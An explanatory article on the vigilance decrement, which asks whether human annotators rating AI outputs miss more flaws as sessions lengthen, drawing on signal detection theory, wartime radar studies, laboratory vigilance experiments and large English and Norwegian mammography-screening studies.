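# Vigilance decrement and fatigue in long annotation sessions

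## What annotators do in a session and how missed flaws are counted

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals as they spend longer on a task. Psychologists have studied it since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, mostly with people who watch a display for something that seldom appears. AI development now employs many annotators, whose work is somewhat similar. They label data or judge the outputs of AI models, often for hours, and part of the job is catching flaws such as a wrong fact, an ignored instruction, or a sentence that doesn't do what it should. Developers use these judgments to train and test models, so it matters whether annotators catch fewer flaws late in a session than early on.

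### One session

Raters are annotators who judge model outputs, typically by reading a prompt with two answers and picking the better one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gathered more than 40,000 such comparisons. The rater reads a conversation and two candidate responses, then chooses one of six steps from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or marks that neither is valid. The rater also writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters may search the web to check a claim but may not ask a language model for help. The conversation averages about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700, so a rater reads roughly a thousand words per item.

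Annotators work at very different speeds. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six dimensions. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, or about five hours for all 60, but the fastest annotator's median was 1.8 minutes and the slowest's was about 7. Employers can also set the pace. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one rater's timer had shrunk from 30 minutes a task to 15, for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words each. The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the article.

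A session is a stretch of annotation without a substantial break, and time on task is how long, or for how many items, a person has worked since the last such break. Comparison work is usually self-paced, meaning the item stays in view until the rater decides or any time limit runs out. Its event rate, the number of items to check per minute, is low, at about 0.2 when each pair takes 5.2 minutes.

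### How the choices train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. Next they collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score for quality. The common Bradley-Terry form predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores, and training adjusts the scores so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers with a flaw that raters overlook can therefore score well.

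The procedure treats each comparison as independent of the ones before it. Lambert doubts that assumption and lists as an open question for the field how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences. Some ratings are never used to train a reward model. Google told The Guardian, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that its quality raters' feedback helps to measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". A flaw missed by those raters would distort the measurement of a system rather than its training.

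### Hits, misses and false alarms

In the simplest case, the annotator either flags an item as flawed or passes it. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct pass. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the annotator flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items flagged.

Computing either rate requires knowing which items are flawed, and in ordinary annotation nobody knows this. Comparisons add another difficulty, since a rater may notice an error in one answer and still prefer it to a worse one. Researchers therefore plant items whose correct answer they already know. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) used planted items while building a test of stereotypes about veterans and displaced people. Annotators accepted or rejected cards with three sentences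 each, and about one card in ten contained a deliberate error. Across 109 reviews of such cards, 20 annotators caught 80% of the errors.

A hit rate alone doesn't show why a person missed flaws. Signal detection theory, as described in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), separates two possible causes. Each item gives the person some amount of evidence that it is flawed. Flawed items give more on average, but both kinds vary, so some sound items look worse than some flawed ones. The person flags any item whose evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound items are, on average, in the evidence they give. A person can miss more flaws because sensitivity has fallen, which makes the two kinds of item harder to tell apart, or because the criterion has risen, so they need more evidence before they flag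 anything. Industrial inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov say this is usually due to a change in the criterion.

The standard measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the area lies. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0, while z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.10) = −1.28. The first measure, d′ (d-prime), is sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell flawed items from sound ones and rises as they get better at telling them apart. The second, c, is the criterion, which is 0 when the person favours neither response, positive when they lean towards passing items and negative when they lean towards flagging them.

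A hypothetical annotator checks 1,000 items, 50 of them flawed, first at the early rates and then at one of two possible late rates.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Late, stricter criterion | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2.59 | 0.45 | 10 | 38 |
| Late, lower sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 10 | 95 |

In both late cases the annotator misses twice as many flaws as before. With the stricter criterion, sensitivity has not fallen, but the annotator has become less willing to flag items, and false alarms have dropped by more than half. Overall accuracy has risen from 90% to about 95% because sound items far outnumber flawed ones, so a manager who tracked only the share of correct decisions would see an improvement. In the last row, false alarms are unchanged and d′ drops to 2.12, so the annotator has become worse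 at telling flawed items from sound ones. The annotator has also become slightly more inclined to pass items.

This separation assumes that the evidence varies as much among flawed items as among sound ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested that assumption on airport screeners. When they told 31 screeners to flag bags more readily, d′ fell, although the screeners' eyesight and training had not changed. An alternative measure, d_a, held steady. It allows for more variation among bags with a prohibited item, which makes sense if some of those items are much harder to spot than others. Flaws in text surely vary in the same way. Applying d_a to the invented annotator, with the slope of 0.6 that fitted the screeners, gives 2.49 early and 2.29 late in the stricter-criterion case. This is a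 small loss of sensitivity, where d′ shows none. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

In a small sample, an annotator may have no false alarms. F is then 0 and z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers adjust the rates slightly away from 0 and 1. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, used a standard correction of this kind. With only a handful of planted items per person, such a correction can change d′ noticeably.

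### Prevalence and agreement

Prevalence is the share of items that contain a flaw, 5% in the example. It affects how many flaws annotators miss at a given hit rate, and it can also change their behaviour. Sterchi and colleagues note that people flag more readily when most items contain a target.

Most annotation projects have no planted items and fall back on agreement between annotators. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

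kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two annotators compare each of 720 pairs of model responses. The two gave the same preference 59% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40, weighted by the size of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their comparisons, but after dropping outlying judgments and items on which raters disagreed strongly. Filtering out the most disputed items raised Dsouza and Kovatchev's kappa from 0.40 to 0.64.

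When flaws are rare, kappa can be very low even if annotators mostly agree. In the first round of the WarBias project, two reviewers of the same item gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.03. Reviewers accepted 90.5% of items, and two people who accepted at that rate without reading anything would agree 82.8% of the time (0.905² + 0.095²). The observed agreement was only 0.6 percentage points higher. Makovska and colleagues point out that the same annotators reached an alpha of 0.89 on a task with more evenly spread answers.

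Neither a high nor a low kappa measures accuracy. Two tired annotators who pass everything agree completely and miss every flaw.

### Position, sequence and the order of items

A position effect is a change in how annotators judge items depending on their place in the session, such as fifth or fiftieth. A sequence effect is the influence of the previous item, or of the judgment on it, on the current judgment, and it can occur at any point in a session. One annotator who worked on the dataset in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported feeling more alert to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to score the next texts lower. This is one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

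Position effects are easy to find but hard to interpret, because several things change together as a session goes on. Practice makes people faster and may make them better. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) put the early phase, in which annotation times drop, at about 25 tweets, and limited its analysis to 50 tweets per person to keep fatigue out. Fatigue has the opposite effect to practice, so a flat hit rate could hide a gain and a loss of equal size. The annotator's criterion for marking a flaw may also drift, for instance when flaws turn out to be rarer than expected. Even apparent signs of inattention can have more than one cause. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the three annotators produced longer runs of identical labels over successive batches, rising from about 1.4–1.5 labels a run to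 1.7–1.9, and kappa fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This could be inattention, but an annotator who has come to favour one label will also produce longer runs by chance.

In the second round of the WarBias project, annotators rejected 31.3% of the first five cards in a session and only 6.9% of those after the fiftieth, while the median time per card fell from 44 seconds to 17. Fatigue could produce that pattern, and so could practice combined with a stricter criterion. Part of the fall in rejections reflects who works long sessions, since the six most prolific annotators rejected fewer cards overall. But each of those six also rejected fewer cards after their twentieth than before it, so the fall also occurred within individuals. The software served disputed and previously flagged cards before fresh ones, which could have left cleaner cards for later.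 A rejection may also be a hit or a false alarm, so the rejection rate alone cannot show whether people were missing more flaws.

Randomising the order separately for each annotator removes some of these explanations. In the first WarBias round, all 16 annotators worked down the same spreadsheet in the same order. Any fatigue would have fallen on the same rows for everyone, making it impossible to separate from differences in how easy the rows were. A single random order shared by all would have had the same problem. With a separate shuffle for each person, every item comes early for some annotators and late for others, so the mix of items is the same on average at every position. Comparing each annotator's early work with their own later work then controls for differences in who stays longest. Shuffling also breaks up runs of similar items, which is why *Improving annotator selection in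 Active Learning* (2025) recommends it. Each judgment still follows another, so sequence effects remain as noise.

The remaining effect of time on task still combines practice, fatigue and changes in criterion. Planted items help separate a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion, and hidden repeats of earlier items help show whether a person's standards have moved. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrasing in research papers, gave two annotators 80 hidden repeats each, and they kept their original label on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches done on different days but stayed flat within each batch, so the change came between sessions and not from hours of work. Because the items came in random order, such drift raises or lowers the rate for every kind of item alike, so it distorts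 comparisons between kinds less than it distorts absolute rates.

There are three competing views on what careful measurement of this sort would show. The first is that annotators miss a larger share of flaws the longer they work, as people who watch a display do. The second is that detection stays steady or even improves over a session when people set their own pace. The third is that hours worked matter less than the rarity of flaws and the order of the items.

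## The view that detection falls as a session goes on

Early evidence for this view came from radar observers on British aircraft that patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines during the Second World War. The observers watched their screens for the small blips that indicated a submarine. They had extensive training and good reason to do well, yet they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring for rare events. In 1943 the air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025).

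### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory as the Clock Test and published the results in 1948. Shalev (2022) summarizes the study in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. The observer watched a 6-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second, and had to report each double jump, when the pointer skipped a step. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of the movements.

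On a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes, then more gradually until the end. Other laboratories soon found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces three early curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate falls from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it falls from around 70% to just above 50%.

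Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. According to Shalev, participants who had a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour, and was warned to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* reports that telling observers how they were performing could reduce or remove the decline.

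These experiments avoid several problems that make position effects in annotation hard to interpret. The double jump looked the same throughout, so later signals were no harder to see than earlier ones. The experimenter knew when each signal came and could therefore identify every miss. The recovery after a break suggests that time on task caused the decline, since an observer who had learned to expect few signals would presumably still expect few after resting.

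American military researchers later confirmed the benefit of rest. Bergum and Lehr's *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (1963) describes 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps, which lit up one after another at 240 a minute, and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light. In one experiment, 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes without stopping, while another 20 had a ten-minute rest outside the booth after each of the first two half-hours. The group that rested kept detecting signals at a high, almost constant rate, while the other group's rate dropped markedly and stayed low. The researchers found the same difference when lamps failed to light 6 times an hour instead of 24.

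The three most effective conditions in the series were rest, supervision, and working in pairs whose members could tell each other about signals. Neither money nor knowledge of results was among them, so feedback looks like a less dependable remedy than rest.

Some evidence also comes from more realistic settings. In a 1989 experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty watched for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and fired at them with a rifle simulator. They became slower to detect the targets as the hours passed, and the experimenters recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

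### A steep drop, then a slower one

*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) is the usual source for estimates of how fast detection falls. It combined 37 studies of simple visual signals. On average, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points, with half of that loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. The hypothetical annotator's hit rate fell by the same amount.

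Researchers still cite these figures, but they are rough. Teichner first plotted all the studies against time on watch and found almost no relationship. A pattern emerged only after Teichner grouped the studies by how well people did at the start. Few studies had measured this properly beforehand, so Teichner used the best score from the first half hour as the starting level. If scores fluctuate at all, picking the best early one makes some later decline almost inevitable. The data can also understate the decline, because many studies reported only averages over 10 to 30 minutes, which hide the part of the curve where detection falls fastest. Results also varied a lot, with about as many studies showing losses below 10 points as above. Teichner called the decline "more presumed than established".

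More recent experiments have used finer measurements and found a similar curve. In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018) had 32 people watch a simplified radar display for 40 minutes. Every two seconds, a picture of two jets near a city appeared for 0.3 seconds. Participants pressed a key if the jets were on a collision course, which was the case in 3.3% of the pictures.

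| Minutes | d′ | Criterion | Correct response time (ms) | Approximate hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 3.88 | 0.22 | 637 | 96% |
| 10–20 | 3.50 | 0.29 | 677 | 93% |
| 20–30 | 3.13 | 0.48 | 675 | 86% |
| 30–40 | 3.22 | 0.43 | 686 | 88% |

The hit rates in the last column are calculated with the standard formulas for a person with the average d′ and criterion, so they are only a guide. They imply a loss of about 10 percentage points by the third block, after which performance levelled off. Here sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter, but psychologists dispute which change usually accounts for the missed signals.

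In demanding tasks, the decline can begin much sooner. In 1963, Harry Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once, and their detection fell from the first signal onward rather than after the usual 5 or 10 minutes. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people detect targets while doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. Performance declined within sessions of about 12 minutes, though the decline began at different times on different measures.

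### Conditions that enlarge the drop

The event rate, which counts harmless events as well as signals, is probably the most important condition. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when events come quickly, people detect fewer signals, respond to them more slowly, and their detection tends to fall more steeply over time. The effect persists when experimenters hold the proportion of signals constant, so signals making up a smaller share of events can't fully explain it.

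Irregular timing also makes performance worse. People can predict events that come at regular intervals and rest briefly in between, but they have to watch all the time when the timing is irregular.

Faint and brief signals also cause larger declines. Making a signal stand out from its background raises detection and keeps it steadier over a session. In one experiment with sounds, a sudden increase in volume halfway through improved detection for the rest of the session. Longer signals are also easier to detect, with diminishing gains up to about four seconds. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, writes that the wartime decline was greatest when signals were unlikely, and greater for simple signals than for complex ones.

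Detection also depends on how predictable the signals are. People detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are frequent or regular. They perform worse when a signal could appear in several places, and they tend to concentrate on the places where signals have been most likely.

However, detection can fall even when signals aren't very rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images that normally lasted 0.8 seconds each and responded to any that lasted 1.2 seconds. The longer images made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream, and detection still clearly declined over time. This matters for annotation because flaws may well be more common than submarines were.

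The evidence on complexity is harder to use. Jerison's three displays produced an unusually early decline, but Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though participants missed a fair number of signals throughout. Later experiments suggested that a modest amount of mental work keeps performance steady, but too much brings the decline back.

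Practice may explain part of this. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise the targets almost automatically. Their detection then stayed stable, and declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate effort. Judging whether an answer follows a complicated instruction surely needs deliberate effort, even from a rater who has already seen many answers.

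After a night without sleep, people detect fewer signals overall, and their detection can fall more steeply during the session. The impairment is worst in the early morning. An annotator who starts tired may therefore show a larger decline than a rested one doing the same work.

### Parasuraman and Davies's taxonomy

In the late 1970s the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies tried to organize these findings by classifying tasks, mainly as simultaneous or successive. In a simultaneous task, the person can see everything needed for the decision. For example, an observer might see two dots and report when they are at different distances from an object. In a successive task, the person must compare what they see with a standard held in memory. The observer might see a single dot and judge whether it is farther from the object than usual.

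The taxonomy combines this distinction with the event rate. Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity declines over time only if the task loads memory and events come rapidly, and that any other fall in detections comes from a change in the criterion. The reasoning is that holding a standard in memory uses some of a person's limited mental capacity, so any further demand should harm performance more. Several experiments support this reasoning, finding that fast events, irregular timing and uncertainty about a signal's location all harm performance more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones.

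See and colleagues tested the taxonomy in *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (1995), which pooled 42 studies. Memory load and event rate did not fully explain how much sensitivity people lost. The loss also depended on whether the task was sensory, such as spotting a brighter light, or cognitive, such as finding a particular combination of digits. Annotation is cognitive, so the size of the decline in experiments with lights and pointers may not apply to it.

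It is also unclear whether memory itself causes the decline, because decisions that draw on memory tend to take longer, and most vigilance experiments count a late answer as a miss. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of memory from the effect of slower decisions. They gave 60 students a 40-minute task with a new pair of coloured letters every two seconds. Half the students looked for pairs that differed in letter or colour, which they could see directly. The others looked for a red "p" together with a blue "d", a combination they had to remember. The researchers first adjusted how long the letters stayed on screen so that everyone began at about the same level.

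The group relying on memory declined more steeply only when the researchers applied a response deadline in the analysis. Without the deadline, the two groups' accuracy fell by similar amounts. Memory load may therefore impair performance mainly by slowing people down, which would matter much less to an annotator with no time limit.

### The argument for annotation

Annotators see one similar item after another, and in many projects most of the items are fine. They judge each one against instructions they read earlier and must remember. Flaws in fluent text are easy to overlook, and the annotator doesn't know which item will contain one, or where. Shalev opens with much the same comparison, noting that a spelling mistake is easy to spot in a single sentence but harder to catch when reviewing a long text.

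Annotation shares some of the conditions that enlarge the decline, but not all of them.

| Condition | Does annotation share it? |
|---|---|
| Rare signals | Often, though the share of flawed items varies between projects |
| Faint signals | Yes, for subtle errors in well-written text; no, for obvious ones |
| Uncertainty about when and where | Yes |
| A standard held in memory | Partly, since annotators can usually reread the guidelines |
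| High event rate | No, if each item counts as one event |
| Brief signals | No, the text stays in view |
| No chance to pause | Usually no, unless the employer sets a tight timer |

Memory load depends on the task's setup. A rater who compares two answers side by side has both in view, which makes the task partly simultaneous. But if both answers contain the same factual error, comparing them won't reveal it, and the rater must rely on their own knowledge or look up the fact. Long guidelines add to the load, particularly for raters who stop consulting them once they feel familiar with the work.

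The biggest difference between these annotation tasks and the vigilance experiments is the event rate. Annotators comparing short stories judged about 0.2 pairs a minute, and the WarBias annotators, who checked short cards, reached about 3.5 cards a minute late in their sessions. Haubert and colleagues showed 30 pictures a minute, Mackworth's pointer moved 60 times a minute, and Bergum and Lehr used 240 lamp flashes a minute.

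A defender of this view could reply that we should count sentences instead of items, because many flaws sit in a single sentence and a reader has to check every sentence to find them. Two 450-word stories contain about 45 sentences at 20 words each, so an annotator who reads both in 5.2 minutes checks around nine sentences a minute. That rate is still closer to the slow rate of 5 events a minute than to the fast rate of 30. The reader can also go back over a sentence, which an observer of Mackworth's pointer could not do.

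On Parasuraman's account, annotators would be more likely to become reluctant to flag items than to lose the ability to recognise flaws. The argument that detection falls during annotation doesn't require sensitivity to fall, but it does assume that results from fast, externally paced tasks apply to slow reading. Critics object that the laboratory tasks themselves create the effect.

If the laboratory curve does apply, most of the decline would occur in the first 35 minutes and would be hard to measure. An annotator comparing stories at the median speed would finish only about seven pairs in that time and, if one pair in ten contained a planted flaw, would see fewer than one flaw on average. Researchers would need to pool results from many annotators to detect the drop, and improvement from practice during those minutes could still hide it. A comparison between the second and fourth hours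 could find no change because detection had already fallen. For the same reason, cutting a session from four hours to two would recover few missed flaws, whereas a break every half hour might recover many.

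## The view that people who set their own pace hold steady or improve

Critics of the vigilance experiments argue that the decrement is partly caused by laboratory conditions: signals appear only briefly, the experimenter sets the pace, and participants lose nothing by missing a signal. If they are right, people who control their own pace on work that matters to them won't necessarily get worse during a session.

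### Inspection and vigilance tasks

Speed, Silva and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, compared the two kinds of work in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (2015). American airports limited X-ray screeners to 30 minutes at a time, and people usually justified the limit with vigilance research. The Sandia team doubted that this research applied to X-ray screening.

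| | Classic vigilance task | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the display | The experimenter | The inspector |
| How long a signal lasts | 1.5 seconds at most | Until the inspector moves on |
| What can appear | Usually one event at a time | Several targets of different kinds at once |
| Cost of a brief lapse | A miss that nobody can correct | Often nothing, because the inspector can look again |

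A lapse is a moment when a person's attention is off the task, so they miss even an obvious target. The 1.5-second limit comes from the meta-analysis by See and colleagues. That meta-analysis is the broadest evidence that sensitivity falls over time, but it includes no task in which the signal stayed in view.

According to *The vigilance decrement*, the psychologist Donald Broadbent similarly concluded in 1971 that performance declines when signals are brief, but that detections hold steady when signals stay in view.

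Field studies of inspectors give mixed results. Speed and colleagues cite one in which inspectors used electric currents to search metal for flaws for four hours at their own pace, and detection didn't change. In another study they cite, airborne inspectors looking for noxious weeds got significantly worse over several hours, but this may not be a good test of self-pacing because people in a moving aircraft don't fully control how long they can look. Inspectors in the field also often search for only 5 to 15 minutes before another duty interrupts them, so their steady performance could come from these interruptions rather than from control over the pace. The same may be true of annotators who stop to write a justification or look up a fact.

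Speed and colleagues still expected inspectors to get worse eventually. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, went further and called the decrement "iatrogenic", the medical term for an illness caused by treatment. He argued that observers don't lose any capacity but adapt sensibly to a bad situation forced on them by others, and that the people who design the displays are to blame for the missed signals. His later paper, *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017), takes a milder position and attributes the decrement as much to iatrogenic causes as to the observer's own limits.

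Hemmerich and colleagues reply that the decrement also occurs outside the laboratory. Drivers of partly automated cars detect fewer critical events as time passes, and people doing surveillance and military monitoring show similar declines. This is a good answer to the claim that the laboratory creates the whole effect, but a weaker one on pacing, because drivers can't set the pace of events on the road.

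The wartime radar observers' detection fell even though they were hunting submarines, which weakens the argument about stakes. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that rewards improve performance only briefly, whereas control over the pace can help. Low stakes therefore seem to be the least important of the three supposed faults of laboratory studies.

### A million mammograms

Breast screening provides a much larger test. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used records from 46 English screening centres over a year that began in 2012. The records came from a trial that tested whether two experts would find more cancers if they read in opposite orders, and found that they did not. The researchers found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real work, although a medical database listed 608 papers on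 the subject.

The data cover 1,069,566 women and 360 experts, who were radiologists, breast clinicians or specially qualified radiographers. Two experts examined each woman's mammograms and decided whether to recall her for more tests, so a recall is equivalent to flagging an item. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, or 8.2 per 1,000. Doctors diagnosed another 2,046 after symptoms appeared within three years. Altogether, about 1% of the women had cancer, so cancers were about as rare as the double jumps on Mackworth's clock.

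The screening software recorded the time of every decision. The researchers counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break, and tracked experts' performance up to the 200th woman after each break. They analysed only the first expert's decisions, because the second could often see what the first had decided.

| Women examined since the last break | Recall rate | Mean time per woman (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
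| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 |

Experts became faster and recalled fewer women, while the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. The median time was 36 seconds per woman, so 200 women took a typical expert about two hours. In Teichner's pooled laboratory data, nearly all the loss came within 35 minutes.

About half of the fall in recalls came by the 40th woman, and half of the gain in speed by the 20th. An earlier, smaller study, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), found the start of this pattern in four years of records from seven readers at one English centre. The readers' recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

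After a rest, Mackworth's laboratory observers regained the detections they had lost, whereas the English experts mostly went back to making more false alarms. After at least eight hours away, the experts began by recalling about 5% of women, and the rate fell to 3.5% by the 200th woman. With all breaks of 20 minutes or more included, the rate started at about 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. A short break seems to have only partly restored their initial recall rate. The general pattern was the same when the researchers defined a break as 10, 60, 180 or 480 minutes without a decision.

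Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in accuracy. It does benefit the women, since in a programme that screens two million a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. But 99% of the women had no cancer, so overall accuracy rises whenever experts recall fewer people, as it did for the hypothetical annotator with the stricter criterion. The researchers interpret the result as a stricter criterion with about the same d′, which means the experts' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue held steady but didn't improve.

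"No significant change" in detection is also compatible with a modest loss. The central estimate was a 0.2% fall in the odds of detecting a cancer for every five extra women, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 100 women, this is a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Cancers are rare enough that, even with a million women, the study can't rule out a decline of practical importance, though it does make a decline like the one on Mackworth's clock look unlikely.

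### Ruling out other explanations

Nobody assigned the experts to long or short sessions, so the researchers had to consider other reasons why recalls might fall.

Experts recalled fewer women and sped up because of how far they were into the session, not because the women at the start of a batch differed from those at the end. In half of the trial, the two experts read the same batch in opposite orders. If clinics had happened to see higher-risk women first, recalls would have risen over the session for the expert who started from the other end. Instead, recalls fell and experts sped up in both directions. This comparison covers only about the first 60 women, since batches were fairly short.

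Another possibility is that the experts who read for longest recalled fewer women anyway, much as the most prolific WarBias annotators rejected fewer cards. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a minimum length, so that the same sessions supplied both the early and the late cases. The fall in recalls appeared at every minimum length they tried.

Experts might also have put difficult cases aside for later. The software recorded when they read cases out of order, and the researchers excluded those cases. Including them did not change the conclusions.

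These checks are convincing for the fall in recalls, but they can't show how experts would have done if they had to keep going, because everyone in the study could stop when they liked. An expert who felt tired after 80 women's cases could take a break, so the study might never record how they read a 150th case while tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention this freedom as one possible reason why they found no decrement. An annotator who has to finish a quota by the end of the day may be less free to stop.

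### Norway's small decline

A Norwegian study of similar size did find a loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists of mammograms from 610,104 women. In this study, a session ended when at least 15 minutes passed between decisions. Each radiologist scored each breast from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and any score of 2 or more sent the case to a joint discussion. A false alarm therefore means one radiologist's mistaken suspicion, which may not have led to a recall.

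Between the 10th and 100th positions, correct detections fell 5%, from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings. False alarms fell about 15%, from 5.4% of readings to 4.6%. (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put this fall at 19%, but the Norwegian paper's own estimates give about 15%.) Radiologists' median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the effect on detections.

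The next table gives their estimated rates, with false alarms now given as a share of healthy cases. The last two columns come from applying the standard formulas to those rates.

| Position in session | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

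The hit rate drops by six percentage points over 300 cases while d′ hardly changes, so nearly all of the loss seems to come from a stricter criterion. If cancers vary in visibility as much as the prohibited items in Sterchi and colleagues' baggage study did, the alternative sensitivity measure d_a would show a somewhat larger drop, from 2.65 to 2.48.

The Norwegian data have weaknesses that the English data lack. Radiologists could sort the cases, and colleagues sometimes seem to have warned them about suspicious ones. The detection rate was 7.2 per 1,000 for the first three cases in a session and 3.8 for those after the 66th, a gap far too big for fatigue to explain. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of their main estimates, but sorting may have affected later positions too. If radiologists dealt with the most obvious cancers early, the remaining ones would be harder,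 and the hit rate would fall without anyone getting tired. The study also counted a miss only when the other radiologist flagged the cancer, so it leaves out cancers that both overlooked.

### Why a stricter criterion can be cheap or costly

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts in both countries became stricter as they worked. They suggest this reduced detections more in Norway because the Norwegians started from a different operating point, meaning a different combination of hit rate and false alarm rate.

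Suppose an inspector with a d′ of 2.5 starts out very lenient, with a false alarm rate of 20%, and becomes strict enough to cut it to 15%. The hit rate falls from 95% to 93%. If the same inspector instead starts at 6% and cuts the false alarm rate to 1%, also a five-point reduction, the hit rate falls from 83% to 57%. A lenient inspector flags many items that are only faintly suspicious, and few of these are real targets, so the inspector can stop flagging them and lose few hits. A strict inspector already passes those items, and can only reduce false alarms further by passing items that look quite bad, which are more often real targets.

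The principle is sound, but the evidence that it distinguishes the two countries is poor. The English paper's discussion compares 88 detected cancers per 1,000 women in England with 42 in Norway, but the English count of 8,761 cancers gives 8.2 per 1,000, and the Norwegian counts give about 4.9 per 1,000 examinations. More importantly, a higher detection rate may only mean that there were more cancers to find. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the two populations differ in risk and in how often women attend.

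False alarm rates indicate more directly how strict the readers were. English experts had a false alarm rate of 4.3% over roughly the first 30 cases after a break, compared with 5.2% for Norwegian radiologists at the 10th position. If anything, the Norwegians seem to have been more lenient, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because a Norwegian flag only led to a discussion.

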